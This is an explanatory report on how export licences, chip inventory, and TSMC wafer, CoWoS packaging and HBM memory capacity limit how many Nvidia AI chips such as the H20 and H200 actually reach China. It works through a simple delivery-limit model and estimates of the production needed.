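# Chip Supply and Export Licences: How Inventory and Fabrication Capacity Limit What AI Chip Export Policy Delivers

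## What an export licence permits and what a delivery requires

An export licence is a government's permission to ship up to a stated quantity of a controlled good to a named buyer. It does not oblige anyone to buy, make or deliver the good. The United States requires such licences for sales of advanced AI chips to China, and in December 2025 President Donald Trump announced that China could buy the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip. By 11 May 2026 companies had asked to sell about 3.4 million chips and the US government had approved about 880,000, but there was no record of any shipment under those approvals. A shortage of factory capacity is only one possible reason for a small delivery. The licence's own terms, Chinese customs and the buyers' plans can also limit how many chips reach data centres.

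### Accelerators, their makers and their buyers

An accelerator is a processor for training and running AI models. Nvidia designs accelerators and leaves the manufacturing to TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC is a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. It forms many copies of a processor at once on a wafer, a silicon disc 300 mm across. In a separate step called advanced packaging, TSMC mounts the processor beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on a common base. TSMC calls its version CoWoS. The memory comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. A finished accelerator therefore needs wafer, packaging and memory capacity, and spare capacity in one does not make up for a shortage in another.

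Nvidia's recent chip generations are Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin. The H100 (2022) and H200 (2024) are both Hopper chips with the same processor, but the H200 uses a newer type of memory and has six stacks of it instead of five. TSMC makes Hopper and Blackwell chips with the same 4-nanometre process, so *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report by the think tank Institute for Progress, warns that when supply is short, making Hoppers for China would mean fewer Blackwells for the United States and its allies.

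Most of these chips go in bulk to cloud companies and AI developers. In June 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 Blackwell-generation GB200s in its Colossus fleet. The large Chinese customers include Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said the company would make four to five million AI chips in 2025, according to Chris McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025). Separate reporting put the Hopper share at a fifth, or 800,000 to a million chips worldwide.

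### US controls on chips for China

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, grants export licences for goods that have both civilian and military uses. Its authority extends to chips from Taiwan because US law also covers foreign-made goods with more than a minimal share of American content.

In October 2022 BIS restricted sales to China of chips at or above the level of Nvidia's A100, a 2020 design. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links between chips. A year later BIS restricted those too, by setting limits on total processing performance (TPP), its measure of a chip's speed, and on performance density, which relates that speed to the chip's area. Nvidia then cut the Hopper design down further to make the H20. In April 2025 the Trump administration halted H20 exports by requiring a licence. Three months later it assured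 Nvidia that shipments could resume, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. BIS approved sales in August on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). By then Chinese regulators had raised security concerns about the H20.

Trump announced the H200 policy on 8 December 2025, with a 25% payment to the government attached. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put it into effect on 15 January. The bureau had previously reviewed such applications under a presumption of denial. The new rule allowed case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, provided the exporter met conditions on security, testing and US supply. One condition was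 a promise not to use factory capacity for China that would otherwise have made chips for American customers. The trade stopped in November 2026, at least for a time. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products in the quarter to 25 October and was no longer shipping them. She gave no reason.

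The January limits fall between Hopper and Blackwell. TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H200 performs 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832.

| Chip | Generation | TPP | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Below the January 2026 limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
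| H20 | Hopper, cut down for China | 2,368 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | Yes |
| H200 | Hopper | 15,832 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | Yes |
| B300 | Blackwell | about 60,000 | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | No |

The H20's TPP is calculated from the 8-bit speed given in Architects' Tech Alliance's *Analysis of Nvidia's China‑Specific Cut‑Down GPUs*, and the B300's from the 4-bit speed given in TweakTown's *NVIDIA Blackwell B30A being prepped for China*.

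By TPP the H200 is 6.7 times as fast as the H20, but its memory bandwidth is only a fifth higher. Bandwidth measures how quickly data moves on and off the chip, and it often matters more than TPP for running a finished model. The H20 was therefore poor for training but respectable for some everyday use. Part of the B300's lead over the H200 comes from calculating with 4-bit numbers, which Hopper chips such as the H200 cannot do. Most training probably did not yet use 4-bit numbers in late 2025, so the B300's lead for that work was smaller. The Institute for Progress estimates that on 8-bit work the H200 delivers about 70% of the B300's training performance per dollar. A buyer can make up much of the difference by buying more H200s, provided enough are available.

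### The terms of a licence

Under *§ 750.7 Issuance of licenses*, an export licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) covers only the items, uses and parties in the application, and it caps the quantity and dollar value. It generally runs for four years, and BIS can revoke all or part of it without notice.

The section sets no minimum shipment, and it provides for both production delays and unused licences. BIS may extend a licence when "production lead time" prevents export before the expiry date, and exporters must keep their licences on file "whether used or unused".

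The quantity on a licence is also a weak guide to demand. The regulatory text in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 748*, current to August 2026, requires a purchase order with every application for advanced AI chips, and BIS will generally license no more than the quantity on that order. The order may be contingent on approval, so it can lapse if BIS refuses, which weakens the link between licences and real customers. It is unclear whether BIS still enforces the requirement, which may be left over from the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The Trump administration rescinded that rule in May 2025, but the next paragraph of the text still refers to its national allocations of computing power.

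### From request to installation

Supplying a chip under an export licence involves seven stages: licence application, licence approval, order, manufacture, export, admission by the importing country, and installation. The order can vary. A customer may order chips before BIS has decided on the licence, and if Nvidia has finished chips in stock, manufacture came before all the other stages.

H200 chips take an unusually indirect route to China. They travel from Taiwan to the United States, where the government collects a 25% import tariff and an independent laboratory tests a sample, before going on to China. The government takes its share through an import tariff because US law bars fees for export licences and the Constitution bars taxes on exports. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) describes it as debatable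 whether this solves the legal problem. The route also affects supply, because a chip that has a licence and a buyer and is ready to ship can still be waiting for a test.

The importing government decides whether chips may enter its country, and a US export licence cannot override that decision. In the week that BIS published its rule, Chinese customs authorities told agents that the H200 could not enter the country, according to a Reuters report cited by Nextgov in *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200*. Six months later, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress of "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", as AsiaOne reported in *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

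Installing chips requires a building, cooling and a lot of electricity. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reports that Beijing had begun to let some chips through, but that most of the licensed ones had to stay in Hong Kong, which cannot power them. A chip in a warehouse there counts as an export in American statistics but adds no computing power.

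### The smallest quantity sets the limit

A simple model covers most of this. For a given chip, destination and period, let L be the quantity that exporters may still ship under their licences, S the stock on hand, Q the new output that the seller allots to those buyers, M the quantity that the importing country admits, and W the quantity that the buyers want at the going price. Deliveries D then satisfy

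D ≤ min(L, S + Q, M, W).

The smallest of the four terms is the binding limit on the quantity delivered. Raising any of the others does not allow more deliveries unless the smallest also rises. The formula gives a maximum rather than a forecast, since a late test or a missed flight can hold deliveries below it. It also doesn't cover what happens to the chips after delivery. If buyers lack the electricity to run the chips, they will either want fewer of them, which lowers W, or store them.

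In a hypothetical quarter, BIS has licensed 500,000 chips. The seller has 60,000 in stock and can allot another 90,000 from new production, so 150,000 are available. The importing country will admit 200,000, and buyers want 400,000. At most 150,000 chips can arrive, even if BIS doubles the licensed quantity to a million. The table shows this case and some others, in thousands of chips.

| Case | Licensed | Available | Admitted | Wanted | Most that can arrive |
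|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 500 | 150 | 200 | 400 | 150 |
| BIS doubles the licensed quantity | 1,000 | 150 | 200 | 400 | 150 |
| The foundry makes 100 more | 500 | 250 | 200 | 400 | 200 |
| The importing country admits only 20 | 500 | 150 | 20 | 400 | 20 |
| BIS licenses only 120 | 120 | 150 | 200 | 400 | 120 |

If the foundry makes 100,000 more chips, deliveries rise by only 50,000, because admission then becomes the binding limit. Raising the licensed quantity has no effect, but cutting it below 150,000 would immediately make the licence the binding limit. If the seller uses up its stock of 60,000 chips this quarter and production stays the same, only 90,000 chips will be available next quarter.

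Because licences name their buyers, the limit on deliveries can be lower than national totals suggest. Suppose one company has a licence for 100,000 chips and its government's permission to import 10,000, while a second has a licence for 10,000 and permission to import 100,000. Licences and import permissions each total 110,000, but no more than 20,000 chips can arrive unless the licences or permissions are changed. The safe method is to take the smallest quantity for each buyer and add these up. Published figures rarely have enough detail for this, so estimates based on totals tend to be too high.

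The more serious objection to the model is that its terms affect one another. A seller has little reason to order chips for a market it isn't allowed to supply, so a licence granted today can raise Q a few quarters from now. Chinese officials may admit more or fewer foreign chips depending on how many China's own factories produce. The claim that a larger licence changes nothing therefore holds while production plans are already fixed, but over a longer period the seller may book capacity because it has the licence.

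Inventory is often the best evidence of what is limiting deliveries. Unused licences and empty warehouses suggest that supply is short, though weak demand can produce the same pattern. Full warehouses suggest an obstacle after manufacturing. In November 2026, around 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. TSMC had already made those chips, so more foundry capacity would only have added to the stock awaiting approval.

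## What limits how many accelerators can be made

Once Nvidia has run down its inventory, it can deliver only what its suppliers make. In 2025, packaging limited production the most until about the spring, and memory did after that. Wafers were comparatively easy to get. By late 2026 all three were in short supply, and memory was probably still the scarcest.

The best public evidence comes from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how much of the world's wafer, packaging and memory supply goes into accelerators from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. The companies don't publish these quantities, so the group infers them from revenue and inventories. Its annual totals are more reliable than its quarterly figures.

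### Wafer processing

TSMC builds a processor on the wafer layer by layer, projecting patterns with light and then etching or depositing material. This usually takes about three months for advanced chips. The finished wafer then needs one to four weeks of testing and cutting before packaging can start. Epoch AI allows ten weeks in total from the finished wafer to the sale of the accelerator, so chips that TSMC starts in January are normally ready around June.

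TSMC has roughly 90% of the world's capacity for these processes. Epoch AI estimates that foundries made about 2.4 million wafers in the 5-nanometre family and another 1.4 million at 3 nanometres in 2025. The 5-nanometre family includes the 4-nanometre process used for Hopper and Blackwell. Accelerators from the four designers took only about a tenth of these 5- and 3-nanometre wafers. Apple alone probably used more 3-nanometre wafers than those accelerators did.

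On its earnings call of 15 October, TSMC reported third-quarter revenue of $46.7 billion, with 33% of wafer revenue coming from its 3-nanometre process and 28% from its 5-nanometre family (transcribed in 张, *台积电法说会*, 2026). If wafers still account for about 85% of total revenue and prices have not changed since 2025, TSMC shipped roughly 650,000 wafers at 3 nanometres and 630,000 in the 5-nanometre family, compared with 330,000 and 620,000 a year earlier by the same method. Any price rises since 2025 would make the 2026 figures too high. Even so, 3-nanometre output has clearly grown a lot, while output in the 5-nanometre family, which includes the H200's process, has barely changed. TSMC is converting some of its 5-nanometre equipment to 3-nanometre work.

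Customers secure capacity by planning with TSMC years in advance. TSMC also talks to its customers' customers, and it has sent teams to check that American data centres are being built and will have electricity. In September 2026, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) cited supply chain sources as saying that Nvidia and Apple still dominated TSMC's advanced processing and packaging, while Amazon's chip unit had recently gained more 3-nanometre capacity. A large unplanned order therefore has to take capacity planned for another customer or wait for TSMC to find extra output.

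### Advanced packaging

A processor and its memory exchange so much data that ordinary packaging can't provide enough connections. CoWoS packaging connects them through an interposer, a thin layer with very fine wiring, which sits on a larger base called a substrate. Packaging, final assembly and testing together take about eight weeks. A failed package is expensive because it usually means throwing away a good processor and all its memory, but failures are rare. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands*, puts the share of good packages above 98%.

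CoWoS packaging comes in more than one version. Hopper chips, Google's TPUs, AMD's accelerators and Amazon's Trainium chips use CoWoS-S, which has a single piece of silicon as the interposer. Blackwell uses CoWoS-L, which connects the chips with small silicon bridges and allows a larger package. Published capacity figures usually combine the versions, so they can hide a shortage of one and a surplus of another.

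TSMC doesn't disclose its packaging capacity. The figures below for years up to 2025 are the industry estimates that Epoch AI uses. The 2026 range is from the market researcher TrendForce, as cited in *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* (techsoda, 2026). *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) attributes the 2027 figure to market chatter. The 2028 target comes from a Taiwanese report relayed by *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (AsiaAI.FYI, 2026).

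| End of year | CoWoS capacity, wafers a month |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 |
| 2026 | 120,000–140,000 |
| 2027 | at least 200,000 |
| 2028 | 260,000 |

Epoch AI assumed only 90,000 to 110,000 for the end of 2026, so these estimates are far from settled, though all of them imply very fast growth. Still, C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, said in July 2026 that capacity was "extremely tight", as Wang reported in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (2026). Outside packaging companies are expanding too, and TSMC's view is that more packaging elsewhere would help it sell more wafers, according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026).

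### High-bandwidth memory

An HBM stack is usually eight or twelve memory dies placed on top of one another, with electrical connections running vertically through the silicon. Packaging can't begin until the stacks are ready, so late memory deliveries can hold up finished processors. Epoch AI assumes that memory goes into an accelerator about eight weeks before the accelerator is sold, though the lag may be as long as 16 weeks. Before that, the memory maker needs time to process and stack the dies.

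Micron put the world HBM market at about $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. SK Hynix has long been the largest supplier, but the investment firm Bernstein estimated that Samsung overtook it in HBM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 (권 and 박, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"*). Micron is smaller, with HBM revenue of nearly $2 billion in the last quarter of its 2025 financial year.

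Buyers reserve memory further ahead than anything else in the chip. SK Hynix has signed long-term agreements with 14 large customers that cover more than half of its production capacity for 2027 and 2028, as Nam reported in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (2026). The agreements normally run for five years and keep prices within a negotiated range, and customers pay deposits so that their plans turn into orders. SK Hynix described its HBM and ordinary memory as effectively sold out through 2029, counting the demand still under negotiation. It had already settled HBM volumes and prices for 2027 with its main customers.

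Major customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines and the lithography machines inside them, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Nvidia buys parts well before it needs them. It held $21.4 billion of inventory in January 2026, including $3.8 billion of raw materials. Epoch AI assumes that about half of the raw materials for Nvidia's data-centre chips was HBM.

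### Testing and server assembly

After final testing, Nvidia's customers usually receive H200s on boards of eight. In December 2025 Reuters reported that one of these boards was expected to sell for around 1.5 million yuan in China. Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron, all based in Taiwan, then combine the boards with ordinary processors, memory, network equipment, power supplies and cooling. This work generally takes weeks, and a company can add an assembly line much faster than it can build a chip factory.

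Missing parts can still delay servers. An analyst on TSMC's October 2026 call mentioned substrates and the lasers in network equipment among the possible limits on AI construction. Servers also need a lot of ordinary memory, and SK Hynix has sold out of both that and HBM. Epoch AI's estimates only cover production up to the packaged chip, so they can't show how often servers were the limit. The statements from TSMC and SK Hynix all suggest that earlier steps are the tightest.

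### The tightest step in 2025 and in late 2026

The table shows how much of the world's supply the four American designers used, by Epoch AI's estimates.

| Quarter | CoWoS packaging | HBM |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 98% | 64% |
| Q1 2025 | 99% | 85% |
| Q3 2025 | 86% | 92% |
| Q4 2025 | 84% | 97% |

Packaging capacity was almost fully used at the start of 2025. TSMC then expanded it quickly, and the four designers' share fell to 83% in the second quarter. Memory became tighter because Blackwell chips carry much more of it than Hoppers. US export controls had freed some memory for American designers by cutting off the Chinese buyers who were stockpiling HBM in late 2024, but the designers' growing demand soon absorbed it.

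The remainder after these percentages includes other chip designers' purchases and errors in the estimates as well as idle equipment, so it doesn't measure spare capacity directly. The HBM figure for the last quarter of 2025 depends heavily on assumptions about Nvidia's inventory. But the estimates broadly agree with what memory makers said at the time. In October 2025 SK Hynix had already finished negotiating its 2026 HBM sales and expected supply to stay tight in 2027, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix's memory chips sold out through next year upon strong demand* (2025).

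Wafers were a softer limit than HBM or CoWoS in 2025. TSMC's advanced factories were busy, but mostly with chips for phones, PCs and network equipment, so a designer of AI chips could get more wafers by outbidding those customers. HBM and CoWoS had no similar pool of other buyers to outbid. When asked about electricity in January 2026, TSMC's management told investors that its wafer supply was the main bottleneck for AI, as summarised in Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. That answer is good evidence that chips were scarcer than power, but little evidence that wafers were scarcer than memory.

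By late 2026 wafers were a more serious problem. In October Wei said the gap between demand and supply was still large, and he couldn't tell whether it would widen or narrow because customers kept raising their requests (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*). In late November DIGITIMES's *台積電喊話穩住AI供應鏈信心 先進半導體製程產能持續供不應求* (2026) still described advanced capacity as short of demand.

Packaging was also in short supply, though estimates of the shortfall differ. TrendForce expected it to shrink from about 20% early in 2026 to 10% by the end of the year. Parekh, in *AI*, quotes a press report in which Handel Jones, an analyst at International Business Strategies, put it at about 30%. Some of the difference may come from timing or how each analyst defines demand.

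SK Hynix said that customers were asking for more than twice as much memory as it could supply. This probably overstates the shortage, since buyers who expect to receive only part of an order have a reason to ask for more. Better evidence comes from SK Hynix's October call, where the company confirmed that some customers were considering shorter memory stacks, as 董 reported in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (2026). A manufacturer can use 120 memory dies to build ten stacks of twelve or fifteen stacks of eight, so shorter stacks can supply more accelerators, with less memory in each. Designers would have little reason to accept less memory per chip if packaging or wafers were already limiting production.

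Memory supply therefore probably set the limit on total accelerator production in late 2026. This is less certain for Rubin, which also needs 3-nanometre wafers, because TSMC is struggling to supply enough of them. Memory and wafer shortages could each hold back the same product line at different times in the year.

### What 1.3 million more H200s would need

In December 2025, Reuters reported that Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s for 2026 and that Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock. To fill every order, Nvidia would have needed new production of at least 1.3 million chips.

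The calculation starts with the number of processors on a wafer. Nvidia gives the area of the Hopper die as 814 mm². A standard approximation for the number of whole dies is

N ≈ πd² / 4A − πd / √(2A),

where d is the wafer's usable diameter and A is the area of one die. The first term divides the area of the wafer by the area of the die. The second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. If 3 mm around the edge is unusable, d is 294 mm, and the result is 83.4 − 22.9, or about 60 dies.

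Some of the dies on a wafer will have defects. Large dies are more likely to have them because each one covers more of the wafer. With one randomly placed defect per 10 cm², about 90% of 100 mm² dies would have no defects, but only 44% of dies the size of a Hopper. Nvidia recovers many defective dies by switching off the damaged parts, and every H200 has some of its processing units disabled anyway. Epoch AI puts the share of usable dies in advanced processes at 50% to 85%. A yield of 70% leaves 42 usable dies per wafer.

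If 98% of packages also work, TSMC would need

1,300,000 / (60 × 0.70 × 0.98) ≈ 32,000 wafers.

At a yield of 50% the figure would be 44,000, and at 85% it would be 26,000.

The packaging estimate depends on the size of the interposer. Each HBM stack takes up about 11 × 11 mm, so one 814 mm² processor and six stacks cover about 1,540 mm². Gaps and a margin bring the interposer to perhaps 50 × 35 mm. A simple grid fits 30 of these on a wafer. The formula for dies gives only 23, because it works poorly for pieces this large. At a 98% yield, 1.3 million H200s need about 44,000 CoWoS wafers if each wafer holds 30 interposers, or about 58,000 if it holds 23.

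The memory requirement is easier to calculate. Each H200 has six 24 GB memory stacks and uses 141 GB of their combined 144 GB. The chips would need 7.8 million stacks, or about eight million after allowing for failed packages.

The world HBM total is in dollars, so we need a price for the stacks. Epoch AI values an H200's components at $3,480. At its wafer and packaging prices, the processor costs about $425 and the packaging $410. Other parts add $250 to $800, which leaves $1,850 to $2,400 for memory. At those prices, the memory for 1.3 million chips would cost $2.4 billion to $3.1 billion.

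| Resource | Needed for 1.3 million H200s | World supply in 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers, 5-nanometre family | 32,000 | 2.4 million | 1.3% |
| CoWoS wafers | 44,000 | 640,000 | 7% |
| HBM | 8 million stacks, $2.4–3.1 billion | $35 billion | 7–9% |

At the output estimated above for the third quarter of 2026, TSMC would process the 5-nanometre-family wafers needed for the H200s in less than a week. The H200s would take a larger share of packaging capacity, but that capacity has grown since 2025. If it rose steadily from 70,000 to 130,000 wafers a month during 2026, the year's total would be about 1.2 million wafers, and the H200s would need less than 4% of it.

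High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is harder to obtain. The four American designers used about 90% of the world's HBM in 2025, which left roughly $3.5 billion worth for everyone else. The extra H200s would have required most of that remainder, though less than a tenth of the total supply. The 2026 market is larger, but long-term contracts and existing orders cover most of the supply. Nvidia could use HBM that it has already reserved, but it would then make fewer other chips.

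Money is less of an obstacle than manufacturing capacity. Reuters reported a price of about $27,000 per H200 for Chinese buyers, nearly eight times the estimated cost of the components. Nvidia could pay considerably more for memory and still profit, but higher bids don't increase the number of memory stacks made this year if the factories are already full.

The calculation also leaves out production time. Even with every input reserved, the first new chips would take around five months from the start of wafer processing, and restarting an old product can add further delays.

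### Resources that chip generations share

A shortage in one generation doesn't always affect another, because they use different processes and memory.

| Chip | Wafer process | Packaging | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 4 nm | CoWoS-S | HBM3E |
| B200 and B300 | 4 nm | CoWoS-L | HBM3E |
| Rubin | 3 nm | CoWoS-L | HBM4 |
| AMD MI350 series | 3 nm | CoWoS-S | HBM3E |
| Google TPU v7 | 3 nm | CoWoS-S | HBM3E |

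The H200 uses the same wafer process and memory generation as Blackwell, but competes more directly with Google's and AMD's chips for packaging. Industry reports cited by Epoch AI describe inventory building up in mid-2025 in CoWoS-S, the type of packaging the H200 uses, while CoWoS-L, the type Blackwell uses, remained in short supply. Nvidia could have packaged more H200s at that point without necessarily packaging fewer Blackwells, provided it had the memory.

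A B300 has two large processor dies and 288 GB of memory, about twice what an H200 has. The processors in 1.3 million H200s would therefore use about as much wafer area as those in 650,000 B300s, and their memory would be enough for about 640,000. These are the most B300s that making the H200s could displace through the inputs the two chips share. Whether Nvidia would actually make fewer chips for American customers depends on which inputs are scarce when it places its orders.

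Rubin has less in common with the H200, but the two can still compete for manufacturing capacity. TSMC can convert 5-nanometre equipment to 3-nanometre production, so continuing to use it for Hopper chips could slow the expansion that Rubin needs. The H200's HBM3E and Rubin's HBM4 are both stacks of DRAM, the ordinary type of computer memory, and memory makers can shift much of their factory capacity between them. SK Hynix, the largest established supplier of HBM3E, expected HBM4 to overtake HBM3E in both shipments and revenue in the fourth quarter of 2026. An H200 order placed then would require HBM3E just as SK Hynix was shifting to HBM4.

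### Why new capacity takes years

A chip factory needs a very clean building with reliable power and water, hundreds of specialised machines, and months of adjustment before it produces good wafers in volume. TSMC announced its second Arizona factory in December 2022. By October 2026 it had finished the building and was installing equipment, with volume production due in the third quarter of 2027. The company has nearly 20 factories under construction and plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026, but much of the new output will take some time to arrive. TSMC has announced these additions for the 3-nanometre process.

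| Factory | Expected start of volume production |
|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 |
| Second Arizona factory | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Additional Tainan factory | First half of 2028 |
| Second Japanese factory | 2028 |

None of these 3-nanometre factories is for the H200's 4-nanometre process. TSMC normally stops expanding a process once it reaches the planned capacity, and even the 3-nanometre expansion is an exception. A new factory has to earn money for many years, but demand for an older chip may disappear when the next generation arrives or a government changes its rules.

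In the meantime, TSMC is raising output at its existing factories and moving work between processes. This helps sooner than a new building but can take capacity from another product. Packaging is quicker to expand than wafer production, as its growth since 2023 shows, but in July 2026 Chen reported lead times of at least seven to nine months for packaging equipment, not counting installation and testing.

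Memory makers face a similar wait. SK Hynix decided to build its M15X factory in April 2024, began operating it in October 2025 and expected it to reach full capacity at the end of 2026. The company is bringing forward construction of the buildings at its next large site, in Yongin, but it will open the clean rooms in stages and install machines according to demand. That protects it from another memory glut but slows its response if demand keeps growing.

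New factories also add less memory than they used to, because HBM takes more manufacturing resources than ordinary DRAM and each new generation of DRAM process yields a smaller gain in storage per wafer. SK Hynix expects the shortage to last until 2030, even though it plans to invest much more in 2027.

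## Chips already in stock when a licence is granted

A finished chip needs no more wafer, packaging or memory capacity, so it can go to a customer soon after the seller gets a licence. A chip that TSMC hasn't started takes about five months. Deliveries in the first months after an approval therefore depend mostly on what the seller already has.

Reuters reported on 31 December 2025 that Nvidia had asked TSMC for more H200s, with work likely to start in the second quarter of 2026. Chips started in April would have been ready around September. Until then, nearly every H200 that Nvidia could send to China had to come from stock.

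### Finished chips, unfinished chips and commitments

Nvidia reports its inventory in three categories. Raw materials include memory bought in advance. Work in process covers everything between raw materials and the final product, such as processors waiting for packaging. Finished goods are ready to ship. The table gives the value of each category in billions of dollars, from Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2025) and its filing for the quarter to 26 July 2026.

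| | January 2025 | April 2025 | January 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw materials | 3.4 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 11.3 |
| Work in process | 3.4 | 5.3 | 8.8 | 13.4 |
| Finished goods | 3.3 | 3.5 | 8.8 | 6.9 |
| Total | 10.1 | 11.3 | 21.4 | 31.6 |

Only finished goods can fill orders under a new licence within days or weeks. A processor waiting for packaging is still about eight weeks from being finished. Total inventory can therefore be a poor guide to what Nvidia could deliver quickly. Nvidia's inventory was almost three times as large in July 2026 as in April 2025, but finished goods made up 22% of it.

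Nvidia has also promised to buy parts and capacity that it hasn't yet received. These supply commitments stood at $29.8 billion in April 2025. By July 2026 they had reached $279 billion, up from $119 billion one quarter earlier, mostly for memory and manufacturing facilities. Nvidia explains in its *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, part of its annual report for the year to January 2026, that some products have taken more than twelve months to manufacture. To secure supply, it may pay deposits and place orders that it cannot cancel. Other agreements allow changes until Nvidia places a firm order, though changes may cost money.

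If a government closes a market, the seller's stock can keep growing for months because suppliers go on delivering parts for a product that the seller can no longer ship.

### How a licence requirement created a stock of H20s

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China. Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter and was unable to ship another $2.5 billion, according to the company statement quoted by TipRanks. Nvidia had designed the H20 for Chinese customers, so the chip had no obvious second market.

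Later that month Nvidia announced it would take a charge of about $5.5 billion for H20 inventory, purchase commitments and related reserves (Nellis, Freifeld and Shetti, 2025, *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*). In May it booked a charge of $4.5 billion, of which $1.9 billion was for H20 inventory and $2.6 billion for H20 orders it had placed with suppliers. Nvidia attributed the lower total to reusing certain materials, which it did not identify. Memory and unpackaged processors are plausible candidates, because the H20 is a cut-down Hopper.

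So more than half of the charge was for purchases that had not yet arrived. The charge also measures Nvidia's costs, which are much lower than the sales it lost. Nvidia expected to lose roughly $8 billion of H20 sales in the following quarter, which the headline of PGAM's *Nvidia beats on Q1 revenue* (2025) wrongly describes as another charge.

Nvidia didn't publish how many H20 chips it had left. OODA Loop's *Nvidia orders 300,000 H20 chips from TSMC due to robust China demand* relays a July 2025 report in which unnamed sources put the number at 600,000 to 700,000. For comparison, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Nvidia sold about a million H20s in all of 2024.

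Nvidia's accounts give some support to this number. Dividing the $1.9 billion inventory charge by 600,000 to 700,000 chips gives $2,700 to $3,200 per chip. Epoch AI estimates that the components of an H200 cost $3,480, and the H20 has less memory, so the result is about right if Nvidia wrote off the full cost. The match is only rough, because the charge may include unfinished chips and more H20s may have arrived between April and July.

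In June, Fortune (2025) wrote that the chips would "ultimately go undelivered". But in the quarter to 27 July, Nvidia sold about $650 million of H20s to one customer outside China, which let it reverse $180 million of the earlier charge (Nvidia (2025)). The reversal is a little over 9% of the inventory charge, so the sale probably involved around 60,000 chips at $10,000 to $11,000 each.

Sales to China were much smaller. In August some Chinese customers had licences, but Nvidia had shipped nothing under them, according to its *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). VectorShift's summary of the call puts possible sales for the next quarter at $2 billion to $5 billion. At the price estimated above, this would have been 190,000 to 480,000 chips, which the stock could have covered.

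The large orders never came, which Colette Kress, then Nvidia's chief financial officer, blamed on geopolitical tensions and growing competition in China, TrendForce reported in November 2025. Nvidia put its total H20 revenue under the August licences at about $60 million, or perhaps 6,000 chips. Those chips and the sale outside China account for about a tenth of the reported stock. It is unclear what happened to the rest.

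Nvidia had H20s in stock and licences to sell them, so neither stock nor foundry capacity limited sales. The lack of orders suggests weak demand, probably due partly to Beijing's security concerns about the chip.

### The reported 700,000 H200s

Two people told Reuters in December 2025 that Nvidia had 700,000 H200s in stock. One of them said that about 100,000 of these were GH200s, which combine a Hopper accelerator with Grace, Nvidia's general-purpose processor. The rest were standalone H200s. Nvidia planned to offer both to Chinese customers, but a buyer expecting ordinary eight-chip boards might not accept GH200s.

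The first shipment would use only a small part of this stock. Nvidia had told Chinese clients that it aimed to send 5,000 to 10,000 boards, or 40,000 to 80,000 chips, by mid-February 2026, according to a Reuters report carried by The Standard. Both reports relied on anonymous sources, and Nvidia didn't confirm the figures.

There are reasons to doubt that Nvidia had 700,000 chips in stock. The report in The Standard described H200s as scarce because Nvidia was concentrating on newer chips. In November, Nvidia told investors on its *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that cloud companies had sold out of capacity and that customers were fully using their existing Hoppers. Nvidia made an estimated 800,000 to a million Hoppers of all kinds in 2025, so 700,000 would be most of a year's output. It would be odd for the company to hold that many unsold chips in such a market. Nvidia may have kept some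 back in the hope of selling to China, or the total may include unfinished chips and chips already promised to other customers.

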